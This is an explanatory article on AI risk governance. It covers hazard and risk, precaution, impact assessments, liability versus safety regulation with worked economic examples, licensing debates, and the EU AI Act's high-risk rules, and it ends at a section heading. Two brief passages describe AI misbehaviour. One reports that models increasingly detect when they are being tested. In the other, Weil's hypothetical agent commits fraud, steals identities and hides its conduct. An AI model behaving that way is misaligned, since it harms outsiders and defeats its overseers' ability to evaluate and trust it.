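# Preventing and reacting to AI risks: impact assessment, known risks and precaution

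## What prevention, reaction and precaution mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can hurt people, for example when a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, a recruitment program marks down women's applications or a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. The organisations that build, sell, use and regulate such systems can try to prevent harm or react to it. Prevention, which lawyers call *ex ante* action, means acting before any harm occurs, by assessing and testing a system, adding safeguards or keeping it off the market. Reaction, or *ex post* action, means acting once harm or a failure has appeared, by withdrawing the system, repairing it, reporting what went wrong or compensating the people it hurt. Precaution means taking preventive action even though the evidence that harm will occur is incomplete.

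An invented city makes the terms easier to hold on to. It receives 20,000 benefit applications a year and screens them with an AI tool bought from a software company. The tool flags 2,000 applications for investigation, and officials hold back payment while they check. In 800 cases they find a real problem. The other 1,200 flags are wrong, and each wrong flag delays a payment by three weeks. So three flags in five are mistakes, and 6% of all applicants wait for money that the city owes them. Together they wait 3,600 weeks, or about 69 years, for every year the tool runs. (The figures leave open how many improper applications the tool lets through.)

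### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which everyday speech mixes up. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares safety engineering with the safety arguments made for advanced AI, takes these definitions from the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. Many product safety standards are based on that guide, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, defines risk in nearly the same words in its list of definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*).

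In the city, the hazard is a tool that can mistake an honest application for a suspicious one. The hazardous event is a wrong flag, and the harm is three weeks without money. To state the risk, an assessor also needs to know how often wrong flags occur and how bad a three-week delay is for the people who suffer it. The assessor can count the wrong flags, which occur 1,200 times a year, but has to judge how bad the delay is, since an applicant with savings may barely notice a delay that costs another a month's rent.

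An older formula, by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick in 1981, has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. It means much the same thing but is more practical, because the assessor has to write down what happens before attaching any number to it. In an example from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. Its severity may be "critical" if the result is discrimination or incitement that injures several people. Likelihood is a separate entry, so the same biased model might pose a small risk in a tool that suggests crossword clues and a large one in a tool that sorts benefit claims.

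*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "AI incident" for an actual harm and "AI hazard" for a potential one. Safety engineering and incident databases may contrast "hazard" with different terms, so it helps to check which contrast a writer means.

Prevention can either remove a hazard or leave it in place and reduce the risk by making harm less likely or less severe. The city could remove the hazard by no longer using the tool, although human officials might still flag applicants wrongly. If it kept the tool, flagging only the most suspicious applications would make wrong flags rarer, and paying applicants while the check runs would make each wrong flag nearly harmless. The risk of delay and distress that remains after such safeguards is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether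 to accept it.

### Known risks and uncertain ones

The city's wrong flags are a known risk because officials have counted them and know roughly what each one does. Suppose the software company offers an update that also reads applicants' letters, and nobody has tested whether it treats clumsy English as a sign of fraud. The city has a reason to worry but can't put a figure on the risk. If it refuses the update until somebody has run that test, it is taking a precaution.

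The distinction between prevention and precaution rests on one that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. Kaminski's law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) builds on Knight's distinction. An insurer could calculate the probability of some risks. With others, people know that a system will eventually fail but cannot tell how, when or whom it will hurt. Risks vary in how well they are known and how easily they can be quantified, so the boundary between ordinary prevention and precaution is a matter of degree.

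Kaminski classes bans, licensing and "sandboxes" (trials under a regulator's supervision) as precautionary tactics, because they rest on the idea that a technology should stay out of use until somebody has shown it to be safe enough. But the same measure can be prevention or precaution, depending on the evidence of harm. If the city drops the tool because of its record of 1,200 wrong flags, it is preventing a known harm, whereas dropping it over an untested suspicion would be precaution. As evidence comes in, a precaution may become ordinary prevention or turn out to have been unnecessary.

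Companies that develop the most capable models have already acted in this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that several of them released new models with additional safeguards in 2025. Tests before release had not shown that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but the companies added the safeguards because the tests had not ruled it out either.

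AI abilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". The precautionary principle, which has several competing versions, offers one set of answers. Economists treat the same choice as a comparison of costs.

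### When a reaction is also prevention

The same measure is often both a reaction to past harm and a way to prevent future harm. Suppose the city finds in December that most of its wrong flags were for applicants who had recently changed address. It pays the late benefits with interest, which is only a reaction. It also tells the software company, which corrects how the tool handles addresses. That correction is a reaction to this year's wrong flags, but it is also prevention because it should stop the same error from recurring next year.

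The AI Act treats monitoring after release as both reaction and prevention. Under the definitions the European Commission publishes, a provider collects experience from a system in use to identify any need for "corrective or preventive actions". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that tests before release cover the failures testers anticipate, under controlled conditions, while real use brings attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that nobody anticipated. By collecting and analysing incidents, investigators can find causes and make a repeat less likely. Bengio and colleagues report that advance testing of the most capable models has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes evidence gathered after release more valuable.

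In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car did not warn its backup driver until 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a video, with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. The prosecution and settlement were reactions to one death, aimed at the people responsible for it.

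Kaminski compares this with what the accident investigators examined. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, although operators were known to become complacent when automation mostly works. It had also overridden the automatic braking built in by Volvo, the car's maker. In Volvo's tests, that braking would have avoided the crash 17 times out of 20. Five days before Herzberg died, an Uber manager emailed executives urging them to bring back the second operator. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the immediate cause and also criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Although their findings came too late to save Herzberg, any company with a fleet of test cars could use them.

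Paying for past harm can also help prevent future harm. Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that insurers have long used past losses to set prices and prepare for future losses. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them. Legal scholars therefore disagree about whether to classify tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, as compensation or as regulation of risk.

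### Risk assessment and impact assessment

An organisation may have to study a system before releasing or using it. One such study is a risk assessment, which sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* warns against confusing risk assessment with risk management, which is the continuous work of identifying and handling an organisation's risks and includes the assessment as one part.

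An impact assessment is a documented study of who a system may affect and how, made before the system is used and updated afterwards. *The Moral Check* (2026), a review of 130 studies of AI governance, describes an impact assessment for algorithms as a structured analysis of rights, bias and risks to society, with mitigation plans.

The city's figures show why the starting point matters. A risk assessor could correctly report that 6% of applicants suffer a wrongful three-week delay. But suppose that 4,000 of the 20,000 applicants have irregular earnings, and that 720 of the 1,200 wrong flags fall on them. Their rate is then 18%, compared with 3% for the other 16,000. An assessor who starts by asking who is affected would look for this difference, which can't be seen in the average, and would then ask which of these people have savings, whether they learn why the money is late, and whether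 they can object.

Something similar happened in American health care, where hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to find very ill patients who needed extra help. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* that it ranked patients by what their care had cost. Black patients' care had cost less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as less at risk, and it cut the number of Black patients identified for help by more than half. Kaminski retells the case and argues more broadly that risk analysis tends to work with aggregates, which hide differences between people.

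In practice, risk assessments and impact assessments overlap. A good risk assessor will break down the figures by group, and an impact assessment that left out likelihood would be little help in deciding what to fix first. Laws also use the names loosely, so it is safer to go by the questions a law requires an organisation to answer than by the title of the form.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

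Who should carry out these studies depends on who controls what, and the AI Act's terms are now the common way to describe this. A model is the part of an AI tool that has learned patterns from data. The Act defines one sort, the general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. A system is the complete tool that people use. It infers from an input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The city's tool is a system. It contains a model, the form used to enter an application, the cut-off above which a score becomes a flag, and the screen on which an official reads the result.

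A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in its work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. If the city had commissioned the tool and put it into service under the city's own name, it would also be a provider. If the software company had built the tool on another firm's general-purpose model, there would be two providers, one for the model and one for the system.

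Each of these organisations can prevent different things. The model's developer chose the training data, and the software company can change how the tool scores an application. Only the city can decide to keep paying people while it checks them, which may do more for applicants than any improvement to the software. The city is also the one applicants contact when the money does not come. Tran describes how this division becomes awkward across borders. In Tran's example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, the chatbot gives out wrong health information, and the American company's legal responsibility remains unsettled.

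### From responding to harm to regulating risk

For most of the internet's history, governments regulated it reactively. From the 1990s on, legislators around the world held digital companies liable only after an actual breach of the law, such as knowingly hosting illegal material, and not for failing to anticipate harm (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*). Legislators thought that making internet services liable for their users' posts, as publishers would be, would hold back new products. There were exceptions for other technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning, which governments restricted in advance.

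Other fields had regulated in advance for much longer. Kaminski's early example is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American provision that in effect banned any food additive that research showed might cause cancer. American law later moved from such flat bans towards measuring risks and weighing them against benefits. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for instance, the regulator had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it.

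When lawmakers turned to AI, they borrowed mostly from that later tradition. Kaminski compared five texts as they stood in 2023: the EU's data protection law, in effect since 2018; the draft AI Act; a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST; and two American bills, one federal and one from Washington state. All five aimed to reduce inaccuracy and bias before they did harm. The argument for this approach rested largely on the weaknesses of lawsuits. A person harmed by an opaque system may be unable to prove what caused the harm or to afford experts, and many harms are too small, or emerge too slowly, for anyone to sue. A rule about design, by contrast, protects everyone the system affects.

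Kaminski had made some of these arguments earlier and still finds them often convincing, but the article is mainly about the drawbacks of regulating harms as risks. This approach usually assumes that the technology will be used and needs fixing, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. Harms that are easy to count get more attention than others. Risk rules also seldom compensate anyone. Requiring the city to halve its wrong flags next year does not compensate the applicant who borrowed to pay the rent this year.

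The AI Act entered into force in 2024. By January 2026, Tran was arguing that scholars and regulators had focused too much on preventing harm through risk lists, impact assessments, safeguards and audits. They had neglected the questions of who is responsible after harm occurs, what compensation would be fair, and whether victims can get it in time. Some failures emerge only in real use, so classifying risks in advance will not catch them all.

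*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) seems at first to contradict this, because it describes regulators as having converged on duties that apply after release. Its examples are monitoring and serious-incident reporting under the AI Act, continuous monitoring in NIST's framework, and breach notices under data protection law. It also notes that researchers have rarely checked whether specific duties are triggered when a deployed system does harm.

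The two accounts are mostly about different kinds of reaction. The duties on that list give companies and regulators information they can use to prevent the next failure. Tran is concerned with redress for people who have already been hurt, and the law has changed less in that area. The EU revised its rules on liability for defective products, but it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability that was proposed alongside the AI Act.

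## Choosing between acting before harm and acting after it

A government that wants safer AI can tell companies in advance what precautions to take, or it can make them pay for the harm they cause. The prospect of paying also encourages care, so economists treat both methods as ways of preventing accidents and have spent decades comparing them.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a law journal in 1984, Shavell (1983) uses four factors to choose between safety regulation and liability, a legal duty to compensate the people one has harmed. Regulation has the advantage if the authorities know more about the danger than the company does, if the company could not pay for the harm in full, or if its victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth factor is the cost of running each system, which often favours liability.

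### Applying the four factors to AI

The person who takes a risk often knows the most about it. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of somebody chopping down a tree in their backyard, who can judge whether it might hit the neighbour's garage when no official could. A regulator may know more about toxic chemicals, because assessing them takes medical or ecological expertise. AI developers are like the tree owner because they have seen the training data and the results of private tests. But a regulator can compare failures across many companies and pay for research that no single company would fund. Perhaps nobody knows much about the newest abilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

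A regulator also tends to write one rule for everybody. Suppose a national rule allowed benefit-screening tools to wrongly flag at most 5% of applicants. The city in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 6%, would break the rule even if it kept paying people while it checked them, but a city that wrongly flagged 4% and stopped paying them would comply.

Ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it owns, and any harm beyond that costs it nothing extra. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* illustrates it with an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and after a larger catastrophe there might be no working court to sue in. Much smaller harms could bankrupt a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model.

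As Kaminski noted, victims may be unable to prove what hurt them, or may have lost too little to sue. Shavell gives the example of lung cancer, which may come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. A job applicant rejected by a screening program is in a similar position, because employers reject most applicants anyway. The city's applicants know who delayed their money, but few would hire a lawyer over it, so the city might never face a claim.

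Lawsuits cost money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe systems as well as dangerous ones. But each lawsuit is expensive. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that getting a dollar to a victim costs, on average, at least another dollar in legal and other expenses. Insurance could compensate people more cheaply, so the main justification for liability has to be that it encourages people to take care. AI cases may well cost more than average, since both sides would need experts to explain what a model did.

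Shavell found it broadly sensible that society leaves everyday accidents mostly to the courts and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. Some AI harms suit the first approach and others suit the second. If a delivery robot breaks a shop window, the shop owner knows whose robot it was and the operator can pay, so liability should work well. A hiring or benefits tool does small harms to many people who won't sue, which favours setting rules in advance. Advance rules also suit a frontier model that could do more damage than its developer could pay for, although the regulator may know less than the developer.

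### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system with a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Extra testing and safeguards would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the amount, would fall from $5 million to $1 million. This $4 million reduction is more than the $2 million cost, so society should want the company to add the testing and safeguards.

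Whether the company wants to is another matter. In Shavell's model, it chooses the spending on care, *x*, that makes this sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident after spending *x*, *q* is the chance that the company is sued for it, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of harm and assets. A company that has more than $100 million in assets and is certain to be sued would have to pay for the whole harm, so it pays for the care.

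If the company has assets of only $30 million, it skips the care, because reducing the chance of losing them by four percentage points is worth only $1.2 million to it. A rich company with a 40% chance of having to pay also skips the care, because it saves only 40% of $4 million, or $1.6 million.

Two moderate shortfalls can together have the same effect. A company with $80 million would save $3.2 million if it were sure to face a claim, and a very rich company with a 60% chance of facing one would save $2.4 million, so both would buy the care. A company with both $80 million and a 60% chance of facing a claim would save only $1.92 million, so it would not buy the care.

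Courts can raise damages to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the chance of liability, so a company held liable 40% of the time would owe $250 million for $100 million of harm. On average, it would then pay the full $100 million. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so in this example the larger award makes the care worthwhile only for a company with at least $125 million.

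A regulator that knew all these figures could require the $2 million of care. Suppose instead that it mistakenly puts the initial chance of harm at 10% and requires $6 million of testing to bring it down to 1%. It calculates that the testing will reduce expected harm by $9 million, but the actual reduction is $4 million, so society loses $2 million. Even testing that removed the risk entirely would not be worth $6 million, because the initial expected harm was only $5 million.

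| Situation | Company's saving from the $2m of care | Spending on care | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company can pay and always faces a claim | $4m | $2m | $3m |
| Company has assets of $30m | $1.2m | None | $5m |
| Rich company has a 40% chance of paying | $1.6m | None | $5m |
| Well-informed regulator requires care | Does not matter | $2m | $3m |
| Ill-informed regulator requires care | Does not matter | $6m | $7m |

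The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. For most accidents, courts instead apply a negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. A company that spends the $2 million then does not have to pay for the remaining $1 million of expected harm. If the system is worth $2.5 million to the company and nothing to anyone else, the company will release it, although the total cost to society is $3 million. A negligence rule can therefore lead companies to take the right amount of care but engage in too much of the risky activity. A licensing authority could refuse to let the company release the system at all.

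### Using regulation and liability together

In a numerical example, Shavell imagines many parties who could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each party knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range. The best single standard makes everyone spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for those who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those who would cause more. Liability alone does better than this standard when each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when each has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued.

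When a standard and liability are both in force, the regulator can often relax the standard. In the $80,000 case, the best standard drops to $70 and affects only parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The rest spend more than $70 anyway because they fear a lawsuit. In the $60,000 case, that fear is too weak to make anyone spend more than $86.12, so adding liability to the standard achieves nothing.

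Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found a case for using both liability and regulation, but for a different reason. The companies in their model don't know how much care a court will require under negligence. In a 1987 working version, Kolstad and colleagues showed that great uncertainty leads companies to take too little care, while slight uncertainty leads them to take too much. A company that knows roughly how much care the court will require can greatly reduce its chance of paying damages by taking a little extra, so it takes too much. If the court could require almost any level of care, taking extra barely changes that chance, so the company doesn't spend the money.

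They gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of settled expectations. AI is probably closer to genetic engineering, since courts have not yet worked out what care a model developer owes to strangers.

A minimum safety standard makes companies take more care, which helps if they were taking too little and does harm if they were already taking too much. Where it helps, Kolstad and colleagues found that the regulator should usually set the standard below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to make up the difference. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added a mild assumption needed to complete the argument. The model also assumes that companies know the standard exactly and that the regulator always enforces it.

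### The Collingridge dilemma

These calculations need probabilities, which are hard to estimate for a new technology. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed that a young technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The Collingridge dilemma resembles the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, but it places more emphasis on how people come to depend on a technology while regulators wait. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion app, and then ChatGPT, which had been available for only about four months. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, report that many users suffered emotional distress. They think the authority was right to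 act, but by then it could hurt people either by leaving the products in use or by removing them.

Acting early is not always best, because an early rule may target the wrong danger. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. In the city, that might mean using the tool in one district while officials handle all other applications by hand. If the tool proved harmful, the city would still have the staff and the routine to replace it.

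### Licensing or liability

Malgieri and Pasquale want high-risk AI systems to be approved before release. A system would be unlawful until its provider had shown that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. Regulators and victims would no longer bear the burden of proving that it was harmful. They argue that lawsuits take years and often fail to set a precedent before major damage occurs. Companies can treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and enforcement authorities often have far less money than the companies and face systems too opaque to inspect. They add that some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right. Licence fees could pay for better supervision.

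Weil (2025) argues for liability in *The Case for AI Liability*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished. An authority that approves AI systems must decide which risks are acceptable, but experts disagree deeply about those risks, so its rules could easily be too lax or too strict. A court avoids much of this problem because it deals with an injury that has already happened. Weil also argues that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving a system, whereas liability lasts as long as the system is in use.

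Weil is especially concerned about people who never chose to use the system. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done. Unhappy customers can put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor, but these strangers can't. Under Rhode Island law as Weil describes it, they would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible.

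A bill that Weil helped design for the state would hold the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers to extend negligence. One proposal would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability law, which lets a victim use the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect.

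Supporters of licensing can answer that liability does little about harms too large for anyone to pay for. Some supporters of liability agree, including a writer for LawAI who proposes extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a disaster. The developer would in effect pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened. But if a disaster came without a smaller harm first, the developer would have had too little reason to prevent it.

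Weil's argument about disagreement is also weaker than it looks, because the company still has to predict the risk even if a court does not. Suppose the rich company in the worked example believed that the chance of harm was only 1%, and that the $2 million of care would cut it to 0.2%. It would expect the care to save it only $0.8 million, so it would skip the care even if it was certain to pay for any harm. Shavell extended the model to this situation and found that regulation does better than liability when companies badly underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

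Kretschmer and colleagues, who favour liability over licensing, accept in Verfassungsblog's *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023) that governments should regulate nuclear power in advance. But they compare AI to electricity, whose uses no legislator could have listed beforehand. They point out that the draft AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which nobody can check without already having complete or representative data for comparison. They also warn that heavy duties on developers may favour large companies, which can more easily bear the legal risk.

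Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their scheme may not look workable now. They would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, and might require evidence of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. These limits make licensing more practical, but they would exclude the city's tool unless the software company had many other customers.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Malgieri and Pasquale call for licensing as part of a wider set of regulatory tools, and Weil accepts that federal law could combine liability with safety tests and compulsory insurance. Shavell's factors favour licensing where nobody could pay for the harm or victims could not trace it, and liability where the harm is visible and the company can pay for it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which of these situations fits most AI, and whether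 regulators can learn enough to grant licences sensibly.

### How a weak rule can backfire

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a minimum standard can lead companies to take less care, which never happens in the models discussed so far. Their game has a regulator, a "generalist" company that develops a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

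The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one company or both. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist either raises that level or leaves it unchanged. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, customers pay more for a safer product, and each improvement costs more than the last. The companies always obey the rules if they stay in the market.

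Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which revenue equals the product's final safety level and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule and revenue split equally between the two companies, each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the generalist can now rely on the specialist to reach 0.49 by itself. If the split stays equal and the generalist adds nothing, the specialist still earns revenue of 0.245 at a cost of 0.2401, so it stays in the market and complies. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. In the paper's solution, the companies anticipate this when they bargain over the split. The generalist then does half the safety work and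 takes about 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety still ends at 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues proved that in this simple version, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum safety level set for the specialist alone will reduce safety. Only a minimum below the level the companies would have reached without it can have this effect.

Rules for both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They would not do this voluntarily, because if the generalist went to 0.5 on trust, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125. A rule that binds them both stops the specialist from adding less, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

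They also solved 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, varying the rules and the revenue split. Some rules backfired there too, and others left both companies better off. These results come from theory and simulation, without data from real companies, and the fall in the worked case is small. The assumption that customers pay for safety also fits some markets badly. For instance, people applying for benefits do not choose the tool that screens them.

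The game also leaves out lawsuits, which matters for the advice to keep minimum standards low. In Shavell's model and that of Kolstad and colleagues, a single company controls the risk, and the threat of a lawsuit leads it to do more than the minimum requires. When two companies share the work and victims are unlikely to sue the generalist, a low minimum for the specialist could give the generalist a reason to do less. Before setting that minimum, a regulator would need to find out how much safety work the generalist already does, and might have to require some of it by law.

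## Which AI systems must be assessed, by whom and when

An organisation first has to find out whether the law requires it to assess its AI system. The answer may depend on the area in which people use the system, such as hiring or border control, or on whether the system helps to make a certain type of decision. The law may cover only certain organisations, usually public bodies. For general-purpose models, the requirement often depends on the amount of computing used in training, or on what the model turns out to be able to do.

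The EU's AI Act uses most of these triggers somewhere. Its assessment duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because legislators postponed them in July 2026, but organisations are already preparing for them.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others nearly unregulated. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

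The first is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product or the product itself, and certain EU laws cover that product and require an outside body to check it before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that postponed the duties, also narrowed this route. For example, an AI program that decides which lift car to send is not a safety component as long as its failure could not endanger anyone, but a program that stops the lift doors from closing on people is. Legislators also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules and into the EU's machinery law, which is due to have matching requirements by August 2028.

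The second route is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

If the city in the earlier example were in the EU, its benefits tool would be on this list, even if the tool only flagged applications and an official made every decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, describes almost exactly this tool and classes it as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A tool that only chose which official should handle each application would not be on the list.

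The list, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, includes systems that rate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The entry on public benefits has no such exception, so a bank's fraud detection system can be left off the list while the city's stays on it.

A provider can keep a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must do one of four limited jobs:

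- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

According to the European Commission, a system that translates an application can qualify for the exemption, and so can a chatbot that tells an official the applicant's age. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about whether the applicant is entitled to care does not qualify, because its answers would influence the decision. The city's tool could not use the exemption because it profiles people, which means it uses personal data to evaluate them, and a listed system that does this is always high-risk.

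Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, as the law firm Freshfields points out. They must write down their reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see those reasons. Self-assessment saves authorities from examining every translation tool, but it gives providers a motive to understate what their products do.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on borderline cases by 2 February 2026. It released *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

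A system's classification depends on what its provider intends it to do, so a customer can change the classification by giving the system a new purpose. If a city used an ordinary office chatbot to judge benefit claims, the city would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give the city access for testing. The supplier would not have these duties if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

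### What the provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reasonably foreseeable risk is a harm that a competent assessor should expect, even if nobody has yet seen it in this system. The provider then estimates how large the risks are in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. After release, it evaluates further risks that appear in data from real use.

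The provider must then remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

The provider must also test the system before release, against measures and probability limits that it has set in advance. Suppose the software company decides that the tool may wrongly flag at most 4% of applicants in any group. According to the city's figures, the tool wrongly flags 3% of applicants with steady earnings and 18% of those with irregular earnings, so it fails the test. It would have passed if the company had set a single limit of 7% for all applicants together, because it wrongly flags 6% of them overall.

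Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The software company can't decide whether the city stops payments during a check, or how many officials review the flags. The Act deals with choices like these in a separate assessment by the deployer.

### What the deployer must do

This second study is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry one out before they first use a high-risk system from the Annex III list. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. The duty also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for their life or health insurance.

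Many deployers of high-risk systems fall outside these groups. A bank must assess the system that scores loan applicants but not the one that sorts job applicants. A city does not have to do this assessment for AI that helps run its water supply, because Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure. A public hospital also does not have to do one for a surgical robot that is high-risk only under product safety law.

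The assessment has six required parts, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* gives in full. The city might fill them in like this:

| Required content | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The tool scores each application, and an official checks every flag |
| For how long and how often | All year, for about 20,000 applications |
| Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, especially the 4,000 with irregular earnings |
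| Specific risks of harm | A wrongful three-week delay for 18% of that group and 3% of the others |
| Human oversight | Which officials can overrule a flag, and how quickly they must look at it |
| What happens if harm occurs | How applicants complain, who can release an urgent payment, and who can suspend the tool |

The assessment comes before first use, so the city would need to get the percentages from the software company's tests or from a trial. The city has to take account of what the company tells it, so its assessment would be poor if the company reported only the 6% average. The city could ask applicants or welfare groups how a three-week delay affects people. Recital 96 suggests that deployers involve such groups "where appropriate", but Article 27 does not require it.

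Article 27 also sets no level of risk above which the deployer must not use the system. The city could record the 18%, describe a complaints procedure and deploy the system, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, might still prohibit it.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The deployer must update the information when it considers that something in the assessment has changed. Article 27 sets no fixed interval for review, so a deployer that does not look for changes may never update the assessment.

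Once the assessment is complete, the deployer must notify the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act, and send it a completed template. The European Commission introduced a draft of the template on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

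*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities could examine a system more rigorously before they use it. But the paper considers the provider's duties fully harmonised, because one of their purposes is to let AI products circulate freely across the EU.

### How it fits with a data protection assessment

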